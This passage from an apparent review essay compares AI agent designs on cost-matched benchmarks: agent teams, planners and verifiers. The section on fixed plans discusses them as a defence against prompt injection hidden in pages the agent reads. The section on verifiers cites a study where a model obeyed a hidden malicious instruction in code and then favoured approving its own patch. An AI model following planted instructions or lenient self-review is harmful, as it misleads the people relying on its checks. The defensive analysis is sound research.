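Tran and Kiela ran the most direct test of whether teams still help at an equal thinking budget. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue that require combining several facts. From MuSiQue they kept only questions that need four linked facts.

Their single agent made one call, in which it thought and then answered. The teams worked as follows:

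- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps, workers take them in turn, and a final call combines the results.
- **Subtask-parallel:** a planner finds independent subtasks, and workers solve them at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each see the full question.
- **Debate:** two models answer, each criticises the other's answer, and a judge picks one.
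- **Ensemble:** several workers answer separately and a judge picks one.

Each team had the same total thinking budget as the single agent, split among its workers. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, across the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Thinking-token cap | Single | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
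| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At token caps of 500 and above, the single agent has the highest average score. It leads the best team by three points at 1,000 tokens and by almost nothing at 10,000. But Tran and Kiela didn't require the models to use all the tokens they were allowed. At the 10,000 cap on FRAMES, Qwen3 scored 26.3% both alone and as an ensemble, but it used about 1,300 thinking tokens alone and 5,600 as an ensemble. The two designs therefore tie if we compare them at the same cap, but the single agent wins easily if we count the tokens they used.

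Tran and Kiela slightly overstate their results when they conclude that above 100 tokens the single agent was always the best design or statistically tied with the best. With a 500-token budget on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% both as a sequential team and in debate, and the confidence intervals for the single agent and the sequential team don't overlap. However, a few of the published intervals don't contain the score they belong to, so the intervals are unreliable in close cases.

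At a budget of 100 tokens, every team except the ensemble beat the single agent on average. Tran and Kiela put little weight on this because a model can't reason usefully in so few tokens. Gemini's reported token counts were also unequal. With 100 tokens requested on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as a single agent, with 84 reported thinking tokens, and 65.4% as a sequential team, with 281. Google's documentation describes the budget setting as a guide and gives each model a minimum, so a team that splits 100 tokens among several calls probably hits the minimum on every call.

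That can't be the whole explanation, because the two open models kept to the cap and their best teams still led by roughly two to six points. This is possibly because the thinking-token count excludes messages between workers, so a team can do some of its reasoning there without using up its budget.

Gemini's token counts were also unreliable at large budgets. With 10,000 tokens requested on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported usage averaged 1,687 thinking tokens for the single agent, but its visible reasoning came to only about 359, hardly more than with 1,000 requested. Google's service may count reasoning that it doesn't show. Tran and Kiela couldn't control how many tokens Gemini actually used, so they matched the budgets they requested.

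They also added a few lines to the single agent's prompt, asking it to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's MuSiQue score at every budget, including from 26.3% to 35.2% at the smallest, but lowered Qwen3's scores at every budget of 500 tokens or more. A small change to the prompt can therefore raise or lower scores as much as a change of design.

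With no cap on thinking, the single agent still outscored the sequential team on MuSiQue across five Gemini models, up to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, though by 0.3 points or less in four of the five. The single agent also kept its lead when Tran and Kiela had a model thoroughly reword the questions, in case the originals had appeared in training data.

To imitate a model that uses its context badly, they damaged Qwen3's reasoning text before it wrote its answer. With 30% of the text replaced by random tokens, the single agent led the sequential team by 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the text gave the team a smaller lead. The single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70% of the text or added up to 30 irrelevant sentences. The damage apparently didn't touch the messages between the team's workers, which may have protected the team. Random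 tokens are a poor imitation of a real agent's long, orderly transcript, and the test doesn't show at what context length a team would pull ahead.

As with the theorem, the biggest limitation is the lack of tools, so the experiments provide little evidence about verifiers that check tool calls or agents that each gather new information. The models are also well behind today's best, and according to the paper's appendix, each one graded its own answers against the reference. The study is still good evidence that splitting a fixed amount of private reasoning seldom helps.

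### What else the budget could buy

If an addition doubles the cost, it should be compared with a single agent given the same budget. The easiest way to set this up is to run the agent several times and take a majority vote. Suppose an agent gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time and its runs are independent. A majority of three is then right 78.4% of the time. If the agent is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 21.6% of the time. Voting therefore makes an agent more consistent on tasks it usually solves and worse on those it usually fails. If the agent changes a database, the vote has to come before the call that makes the change, because the company can't cancel the same booking three times and then choose the best result.

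An agent needs some sign that its first attempt failed before it retries, which visible software tests can provide. But if the benchmark's hidden tests determine when it stops, the score is pass@k and isn't comparable with the score of a design that has to choose one answer by itself.

Longer thinking is another baseline, but its gains can level off. In Tran and Kiela's study, raising the single agent's cap from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens added less than one point to its average. In that case, the money might be better spent on a stronger model.

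Researchers were already arguing in 2024 that comparisons should account for the resources each design uses. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared seven reasoning strategies by the number of queries and tokens they used. The models of the time were mostly incapable of evaluating their own attempts, although self-evaluation looked like a way to improve results with little extra compute. In the same year, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues added three simple baseline agents to their comparisons and recommended plotting accuracy against cost, so that readers could see which designs were more accurate at the same cost.

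A more complex design can still do better than a simpler one when compute is matched. In *Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation*, two roles running on DeepSeek-V3, one writing code and one criticising it, outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to think for longer, with an equivalent computing budget. More complex teams added no significant gain. Because the two sides used different models, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the critic.

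### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

Recent estimates of how much the scaffold matters disagree widely. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight domains. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold. The 41.4% is the share associated with the models' reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions. The task's domain and breadth accounted for another 30.1%.

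The study tested neither planners nor verifiers, so these figures don't show that either is useless. Both of its scaffolds were single-agent loops, one in the ReAct style and one with structured tool calls. The three models also differed widely in ability, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*General Agent Evaluation* (Bandel et al., 2026), the study behind *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, tested every combination of five agent architectures, five models and six benchmarks. The choice of model mattered much more than the architecture overall, but changing the architecture moved a single model's results by up to 12 percentage points. In an earlier version of the study, with three models, the model accounted for 85 times as much variance as the architecture.

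Other results point the opposite way. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) used public SWE-bench results. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. The median gap between the best and worst model within a scaffold was 12 points. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. Nobody assigned scaffolds to models at random, and some teams work harder than others, so these gaps aren't causal effects. Zhang and colleagues argue that among comparable frontier models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on a shared scaffold, while switching Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

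Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each study included. If two models score 50% and 80%, and a scaffold adds five points to either, the variance due to the model is 15² = 225 and the variance due to the scaffold is 2.5² = 6.25, so the scaffold accounts for less than 3% of the total. If the models score 76% and 80% instead, the model's variance falls to 4, and the same five-point gain accounts for 61%. Because the percentage share mostly describes the researchers' sample, a builder who has already chosen a model needs to know the gain in points.

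The method of analysis also matters. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues adjusted data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for price and benchmark, and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. Adjusting for price probably removes part of the model's contribution, since stronger models tend to cost more. Hardy and colleagues analysed task-level results from the same leaderboard and couldn't tell whether scaffolds or models had the larger overall effect. Most of the leaderboard's benchmarks have only two or three scaffolds, which gives very little evidence about how much scaffolds matter.

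Hardy and colleagues also worked out what more data would achieve. For a benchmark with n tasks and a scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/a + V(rest)/(na)]

V stands for variance, and V(model × scaffold) is large when different models do well with different scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by n but not V(model × scaffold). On the benchmarks studied, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Likewise, a thousand tasks can establish that one planner helps one model, but supporting a claim about planners in general requires testing several planners and several models.

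*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence about rankings. It used eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to test whether an agent's results on a selection of tasks could predict its result on the full benchmark. When the test agents used a scaffold that wasn't in the data used to select the tasks, the best selection methods still ranked agents well, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. They predicted scores less well, explaining 65% of the variation. The paper didn't estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the model and how much from the scaffold. It also ranked complete agents rather than models, so the ranking could be stable even if changing the scaffold reordered the models.

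### A second look or a better model

A verifier can help because it checks the work a second time or because it runs on a better model. If the agent and verifier use the same model, any gain beyond that of an extra turn comes from the separate check, with its different prompt and context. If the verifier's model is stronger, it may be doing the difficult part of the task for the agent. In a block-and-revise loop, for example, the message explaining a rejection can contain most of the solution. Companies may find that worth paying for, but they should compare it with using the stronger model throughout.

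*LEASH* (2026) includes a useful baseline for designs that call in a stronger model only when a weak agent struggles. It hands the same share of tasks to the strong model at random. If the weak agent succeeds on a share w of tasks, the strong one on a share s, and a share f goes to the strong model, random handover succeeds on

(1 − f)w + fs

With w = 40%, s = 80% and f = 30%, that is 52%. A method that decides when to ask for help has to beat 52%, not just 40%, to show that its choice of when to ask improves results.

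### Telling a gain from noise

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that agents' scores on coding tasks varied by 2.2% to 6.0% between runs. Many reported improvements are only 2% or 3%, so a single run of each design can't show that they are real.

Comparing designs task by task removes some of the noise, because both designs face the same easy and hard tasks. In Tran and Kiela's error analysis, a single agent and a sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,000 thinking tokens were both right or both wrong on 979 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions. Those questions don't show which design is better. Of the other 196, the single agent got 124 right and the team got 72. If the designs were equally good, each would be expected to get about 98 right, with a standard deviation of 7. The single agent's 124 is 3.7 standard deviations above that, so chance is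 an unlikely explanation.

With 50 tasks, the same method is much less conclusive. If a verifier fixes seven tasks and breaks three, the success rate rises by eight points, but ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 34% of the time. GPT-4o's drop from 10 retail tasks to six is similarly inconclusive. Even if only four tasks changed, all for the worse, four tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in eight.

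Related tasks make a sample look larger than it is. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) built 320 test episodes from ten variants of each of 32 basic scenarios, and calculated its uncertainty by resampling the scenarios. If n episodes come in groups of m and outcomes within a group have correlation r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, the 320 episodes would be equivalent to about 58 independent ones. Repeated runs of one task also form a group, so four runs of 50 tasks are not 200 independent tests.

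Repeated runs also help avoid mistaking luck for a difference between scaffolds. *ReCreate* (2026) tested one model with five scaffolds on a set of software issues. Together the scaffolds solved 184 issues, while the best one solved 147, and the paper treats the other 37 as failures that a better scaffold could fix. But five runs of a single scaffold would also together solve more issues than any one run. Without those runs, we cannot tell how many of the 37 are due to the scaffolds and how many to luck.

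### A checklist

1. Use the same model and reasoning setting in every role. If the verifier is stronger, also test the stronger model by itself.
2. Match the tools, task information and stopping rules, and put as much work into the baseline's prompt as into the new design's.
3. State which budget is equal. Report actual thinking tokens, total tokens, calls, dollars and elapsed time, including failed runs and every helper call.
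4. Let the single agent spend the same budget on votes, permitted retries, longer thinking or a better model.
5. Remove added components one at a time.
6. Run each task several times and report pass^k and safe success as well as pass^1.
7. Compare results task by task, and resample whole tasks when estimating uncertainty.
8. Test several models and several versions of a component before drawing conclusions about that kind of component.

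## Whether planning before acting helps

Even the single-agent baseline plans a little when it reasons before each action. A separate planner adds a written plan that the agent follows over several actions. Two designs helped establish this approach. In ReWOO (2023), a planner writes all the steps in advance, with placeholders for results it hasn't seen, so the model doesn't have to re-read a growing transcript at every step. Plan-and-Act (2025) uses one model to write plans for web tasks and another to turn them into clicks and typing, and it revises the plan along the way.

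### Fixed, revised and checked plans

For the flight change, a fixed plan might be to fetch the reservation, search Wednesday's flights, quote the price difference, get the customer's approval and rewrite the booking. A company can inspect that plan before anything happens, and a cheap model or ordinary code can execute it. But the planner hasn't seen the reservation. If the ticket is basic economy, which can't be changed, every step after the first is wrong, and an executor that follows the plan will still search for flights, quote a price and perhaps make the forbidden change.

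The more guesses a plan relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong, just as errors become more likely with more steps. If a plan relies on five independent guesses about unread records, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. A ReAct agent can instead read each record before choosing its next action.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which an error in one step carried through the rest of the plan. The agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found the birthplace, Guadalajara in Mexico. The next step was to find the navigator father of a person associated with that region, and the agent returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia. It then had to find who explored the east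 coast of "the region" in that result, which was now a person, and it returned James Cook. In the last step, it searched until the budget ran out. The automatic checks on individual steps passed because each intermediate answer was a name from a retrieved paragraph. A check that compared types across steps could have detected that the plan needed a region but had been given a person.

Revising the plan after each result reduces this danger, since the planner can drop the flight search as soon as it sees a basic economy ticket. Each revision costs another planning call, though, and frequent changes of plan cause trouble of their own. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should replan only when

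A > C(tokens) + C(latency) + C(noise)

A is the expected gain in future reward from switching to a new plan. C(noise) is the loss from instability. It rises when an agent replans often and its plans are poor, because the agent may keep switching between subgoals.

One study tested how often an agent should plan, using Llama 3.3 70B on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and on a search through a graph that the agent could see only in part. In both, replanning at intermediate intervals beat replanning at every step and never planning. On the graph, the agent that replanned at every step also retraced its path most often. Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work well, because it tended to plan always or never. Training worked better. After learning from the larger model's plans and then from trial and error, Llama 3.1 8B slightly outscored the untrained 70B model on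 Crafter (0.387 against 0.379) with 85% fewer tokens. A judge model found that this trained agent completed only 20% of its plans and abandoned another 41% for good reason. Plans don't last long in Crafter, but a planner may have more to rely on in customer service, where there is a policy to follow.

A plan can also be checked before the agent acts on it. *SAGE* (2026) does this with hand-written rules that simulate the plan and report what kind of error they find. The rules use no tokens, but someone has to write them for each set of actions. Afoud and Wu's rules accepted the faulty plan about Cabot. Their model judge had the opposite problem and rejected all five plans it was given, usually because the plan didn't guarantee that one thing would turn out to be the same as another, though no plan can guarantee what a search will return. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tries to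 prevent such objections by telling its plan critic to approve any plausibly executable plan by default.

### Whether agents follow their plans

An agent given a plan in its prompt may not carry it out. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared plain ReAct with five ways of using a plan. One gave the plan to the ReAct agent as text. The other four used code to enforce a structure: a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, subgoals that an orchestrator hands to workers, or several complete plans that the system runs before a judge picks the best result.

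The experiments tested three open models on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world), Mind2Web and WebArena (web tasks), and SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average success rates across the three models, in per cent.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Plan as text | Fixed plan | Revised plan | Subgoals | Several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 36.2 | 39.1 | 54.0 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
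| Mind2Web | 5.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | 23.6 | 30.7 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| WebArena | 36.8 | 37.1 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 43.7 | 48.8 |

Adding the plan as text raised the success rate in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six. Enforcing the plan helped a lot on ALFWorld and somewhat on SWE-bench, but on WebArena the fixed and revised plans did slightly worse than ReAct on average. Revising the plan did better than keeping it fixed in only seven of the 12 combinations.

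The designs with the highest scores do more than plan. Running several plans gives the agent extra attempts, and the subgoal design also divides the work, as agent teams do on the sequential planning benchmark PlanCraft. Allowing three retries raised the subgoal design's ALFWorld success from 84%, 71% and 60% for the three models to 96%, 90% and 81%. The baseline, plain ReAct, may also have been a poor fit for one model. Gemma-4-26B solved only 11% of ALFWorld tasks with plain ReAct and 52% with a fixed plan, a much larger gain than either of the other models made.

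Agents that received the plan as text carried out all its steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On ALFWorld, the rate was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven. These figures are rough, because two people who labelled a sample of runs agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). An agent can also be right to depart from a plan if the plan is bad.

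Oota and colleagues also had a model grade the plans for ALFWorld. Its grades barely predicted success, with correlations of at most 0.18. This suggests that having a model read plans may not be a good way to filter out bad ones, at least in a setting where so much depends on what the agent finds when it opens the cupboards.

Models may need practice before a planning format helps them. In *HiPER* (2026), switching an untrained model from ReAct to a plan-and-execute prompt cut its ALFWorld success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%. When the researchers trained models with that prompt, it generally improved the final result, by 13.1 points with one training method and 4.4 with another. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared ways of eliciting a plan on 40 solvable formal planning tasks, including reasoning first and searching over partial plans. After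 correction for multiple comparisons, none differed significantly from simply asking for the plan, but a test with 40 tasks could have detected only a large difference.

### Three designs on GAIA

Starace ran the broadest of these comparisons on current commercial models and publicly registered the predictions before collecting the data. The study tested ReAct, a planner-executor and the planner-actor-rater design, in which a rater reviews the answer and can send the work back to the planner. Each design ran on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, using 53 GAIA questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2. Starace planned three attempts at each question, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

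A software defect caused 314 of the 348 failures. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own programming library couldn't read. The defect affected only the Claude models in the two designs with planners. The table excludes those runs, except in the last column, which counts them as wrong. Accuracies are in per cent, and a gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's best and worst designs.

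| Model and level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap | Gap with defect runs as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Level 1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 25.0 | 23.3 |
| Sonnet, Level 1 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 13.4 | 6.9 |
| Opus, Level 1 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemini, Level 1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
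| Haiku, Level 2 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Sonnet, Level 2 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Opus, Level 2 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini, Level 2 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The study's headline figure is the 28-point gap for Opus at Level 2, which halves if the runs that hit the defect count as wrong. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. The defect occurred after the software had trimmed a run's history, so it mostly affected long runs, which probably involved harder questions. Leaving these runs out therefore makes the designs with planners look better than they are, but counting them all as wrong understates how well those designs perform, because some of the runs would have succeeded.

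Starace's prediction that the choice of design would move at least one model by ten points at Level 1 held. The clearest case was Haiku, though, and its worst design was the planner-executor, which roughly halved its accuracy. The other predictions did less well:

- Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the design. Among the Claude models this was true at Level 1, but at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all.
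- The planner-actor-rater design was supposed to beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it did so clearly only for Claude models, and without the defect runs Sonnet also gained at Level 1.
- Planner-executor was supposed to help most on questions with attached documents. It didn't, but there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already solved all the Level 2 ones with ReAct.

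The comparison with ReAct is seriously flawed because the agents had different tools and prompts. The ReAct agent had to work through a web browser, while the other two designs had a text editor and a search tool, which often came from the model's own provider. Gemini's 17-point gain at Level 2 is unrelated to the defect, but it could still come from better search. The difference in tools could also explain why ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls at Level 2 and planner-executor averaged 6.4, since browsing a site can take many calls where a search takes one.

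Starace also left reasoning mode off to control costs. With reasoning off, a planning call lets the model think at length when it otherwise couldn't. Models that already reason before they act might gain less from a separate planner.

Comparing planner-executor with planner-actor-rater is cleaner, because they had the same tools. At Level 2, planner-actor-rater was 26 points better for Haiku and 11 points worse for Gemini, and the differences for the other three models were within the noise. But both designs plan, so this comparison tests whether reviewing the work and revising the plan helps, not whether planning itself helps. Haiku seems to need the review, perhaps because it writes or follows plans badly.

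The cost of a correct answer at Level 2 also depended on the model. The figures below are in dollars and include spending on failed runs.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Opus | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Gemini | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Gemini with a planner-executor was the cheapest and most accurate combination at Level 2. For Opus, the planner-executor produced 25 more correct answers than ReAct and cost $41 more, or about $1.65 for each extra correct answer. Without the defect runs, the planner-executor's cost per correct answer falls to $0.60, close to ReAct's. Haiku cost $0.52 per correct answer, but it was right less than a quarter of the time. Starace calculated all these costs from logs, which don't always record searches that the provider runs,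 so the designs with the search tool may have cost more than the table shows.

Starace also measured recovery, the share of runs with at least one tool error that still ended in a correct answer. At Level 2, the averages over models were 38% for ReAct, 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-executor. The 57% depends heavily on Haiku, which had only one run with a tool error in that design and got it right. Gemini had no runs with tool errors in either design with a planner. Over the other three models, the averages are 40% for ReAct, 43% for planner-actor-rater and 57% for planner-executor, so planner-actor-rater's apparent advantage over ReAct nearly disappears. Planner-executor still looks better, but a design that answers more questions correctly will tend to score higher on this measure even if it handles errors no better.

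### A pilot against planning and a trial partly in its favour

Afoud and Wu found a much starker result with Llama 3.1 8B on five MuSiQue questions that each require four linked facts. Among runs with their verification layer, 1 of the 12 that executed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 that did not execute one.

These numbers can't show much about planning in general. The runs repeat the same five questions at temperature zero, so they amount to far fewer than 27 independent tests. (Afoud and Wu describe the repeat passes as identical, but two identical passes couldn't have produced one success in ten runs.) The runs also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Five of the runs without a plan came from the version whose judge had rejected every plan, and two of the runs with a plan came from the same version with that judge switched off.

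The step limit also put planning at a disadvantage. Four subtasks shared 12 steps, so each had three, just enough to search, read and answer, with none left to retry a failed search. Without the verification layer, the agent solved none of its ten runs with or without a planner. In informal trials with larger models, the planner helped the unverified agent. The pilot illustrates how a plan can make a weak model's run fail, but it gives no usable estimate of how often that happens.

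*Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (Liparulo and Pierri, 2026) tests agents on a replica of a commercial hardware-design tool. A request might be to create a component, add a port and connect it. Each element has to exist before a later tool call can use it. In the paper's version of Plan-and-Act, a planner splits the request into single calls, a validator can send the plan back once, and separate ReAct workers execute the steps. The scores below are the share of required calls the agent completed correctly.

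| Model doing the work | Tasks | ReAct | Plan-and-Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six sets | 0.554 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Requests that refer to earlier tasks | 0.113 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixed multi-task sessions | 0.166 | 0.450 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Long sessions with unrelated tools | 0.858 | 0.950 |

Gemma 4 26B wrote all the plans, so Llama had help from a much stronger model. When Gemma also carried out the tasks, planning lowered its coverage on the six main sets. Llama's 0.113 is also misleading because it comes from a setting where the agent started each task with a blank history, although the requests referred to earlier tasks. In the ReAct setting that best suited those requests, Llama scored 0.538, which reduces the gain from 54 points to 11.

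Plan-and-Act improved Gemma's results in long sessions even though the planner was no stronger than the worker. The ReAct agent had the history of up to 60 tasks in its context, while each Plan-and-Act worker saw only one step and a short record of earlier results. The improvement may therefore come more from the shorter context than from the plan. Gemma also made more unrequested calls with Plan-and-Act.

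### Fixing the plan for security

Security can justify a fixed plan even where the plan doesn't improve accuracy. A fixed plan protects an agent against hidden instructions, and Del Rosario and colleagues call this protection control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security.

A fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding harmful steps, but it also makes the agent less adaptable because the agent can't add useful ones. If the search tool fails, or the customer mentions a second passenger halfway through, the agent has to either stop or make a new plan after reading text that the planner was supposed to avoid.

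Designers can recover some flexibility by writing branches in advance, such as refusing the change if the ticket is basic economy and searching otherwise. Which branch runs can then depend on what is in a record, but only branches already written are available. Companies can write these branches themselves as workflow graphs of their policies. But ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, and somebody has to foresee the ones that matter.

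Del Rosario and colleagues also describe a design with two models. A privileged model plans and never sees the raw page, while a quarantined model reads the page and returns only data in a strict format. If the format allows only "basic economy", "economy" or "business", an attacker can make the quarantined model report the wrong fare but can't pass an instruction to the planner, as they could through a free-text field. The planner can then revise its plan with much less risk.

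Another compromise is to fix the overall plan and let a ReAct agent work out the details of each step. Hidden text could still mislead that agent within a step, so limiting each step's tools remains important. Del Rosario and colleagues would still require a person to approve payments and other irreversible actions. The protection of a rigid plan is probably worth some failed tasks if an agent reads strangers' emails and can send its own, but an agent that only looks up its company's own records has less to gain.

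## Whether a separate checker catches what the agent misses

A plan can require the airline agent to check the fare, but it can't stop the agent from misreading the record. A verifier is meant to catch that mistake. It can check the proposed call against the reservation before the agent rewrites the booking. It can also check progress during the run, for example by testing whether the tool results support the agent's conclusions so far. When the agent reports that the job is done, the verifier can check that claim against the final booking.

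Checking an action before the agent takes it can prevent harm, but the verifier has to judge the action without seeing its result. A check at the end has more evidence, but by then the agent may have made an irreversible change.

Verifiers also differ in how independent they are of the agent. The least independent is the same model, prompted in the same conversation to check its work. A separate call gives that model a fresh context. A different model may miss different errors, and ordinary code can't misinterpret a sentence because it doesn't interpret language.

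### Asking the agent to check itself

In the best-known early study of self-checking, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse (described in Song, 2026, *Cross-Context Review*). *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey from the same year, found no earlier work in which prompting alone had made self-correction succeed on general tasks, though correction worked well when the model had reliable outside feedback.

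Later experiments explain part of the problem. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so a model that recovered from 60% of a user's errors would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. Training examples for reasoning models contain many such corrections, so today's agents may have a smaller blind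 spot.

Tests with planted errors also overstate how much a fresh look helps. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known the right answers for the errors they missed, and a new context can't supply that knowledge.

Reasoning doesn't fully remove the bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches either in a fresh context or in the conversation where they had written them. In a fresh context, the models rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model had written the patch in its previous turn and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In another coding test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had obeyed a hidden malicious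 instruction. More reasoning tokens produced no consistent improvement.

Telling the model outright that it had written the patch had little effect. The patch's position in the conversation mattered much more, and the bias was strongest for work the model really had just produced. A company that tests its verifier on a fixed set of examples from other sources may therefore overestimate how well the verifier will judge the agent's actions.

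It is less clear how many more errors a fresh context catches in ordinary review. Song planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The scores combine the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that were correct. One review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and one in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. Two reviews in the original session scored 21.7%. Reviews in every condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Song excluded one of the original-session runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, and couldn't verify the other runs either. The study therefore only weakly supports Yan's advice to keep a reviewer's context separate.

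### Using a different model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured a verifier's value by its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

This is the improvement a system would get if one model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It then accepts 54 right and 12 wrong answers out of every 100, so 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

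Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models showed signs of self-checking in 96% of their answers, compared with only 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

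For the strongest models, the advantage of checking a different family's answers is probably smaller than these results suggest, because those answers mostly come from weaker models and so contain more errors to catch. The tests also used only problems that needed a single answer, with no tools or customers. Verifiers helped more in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

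### Errors that models share

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for verification, since companies usually want an accurate model as the verifier.

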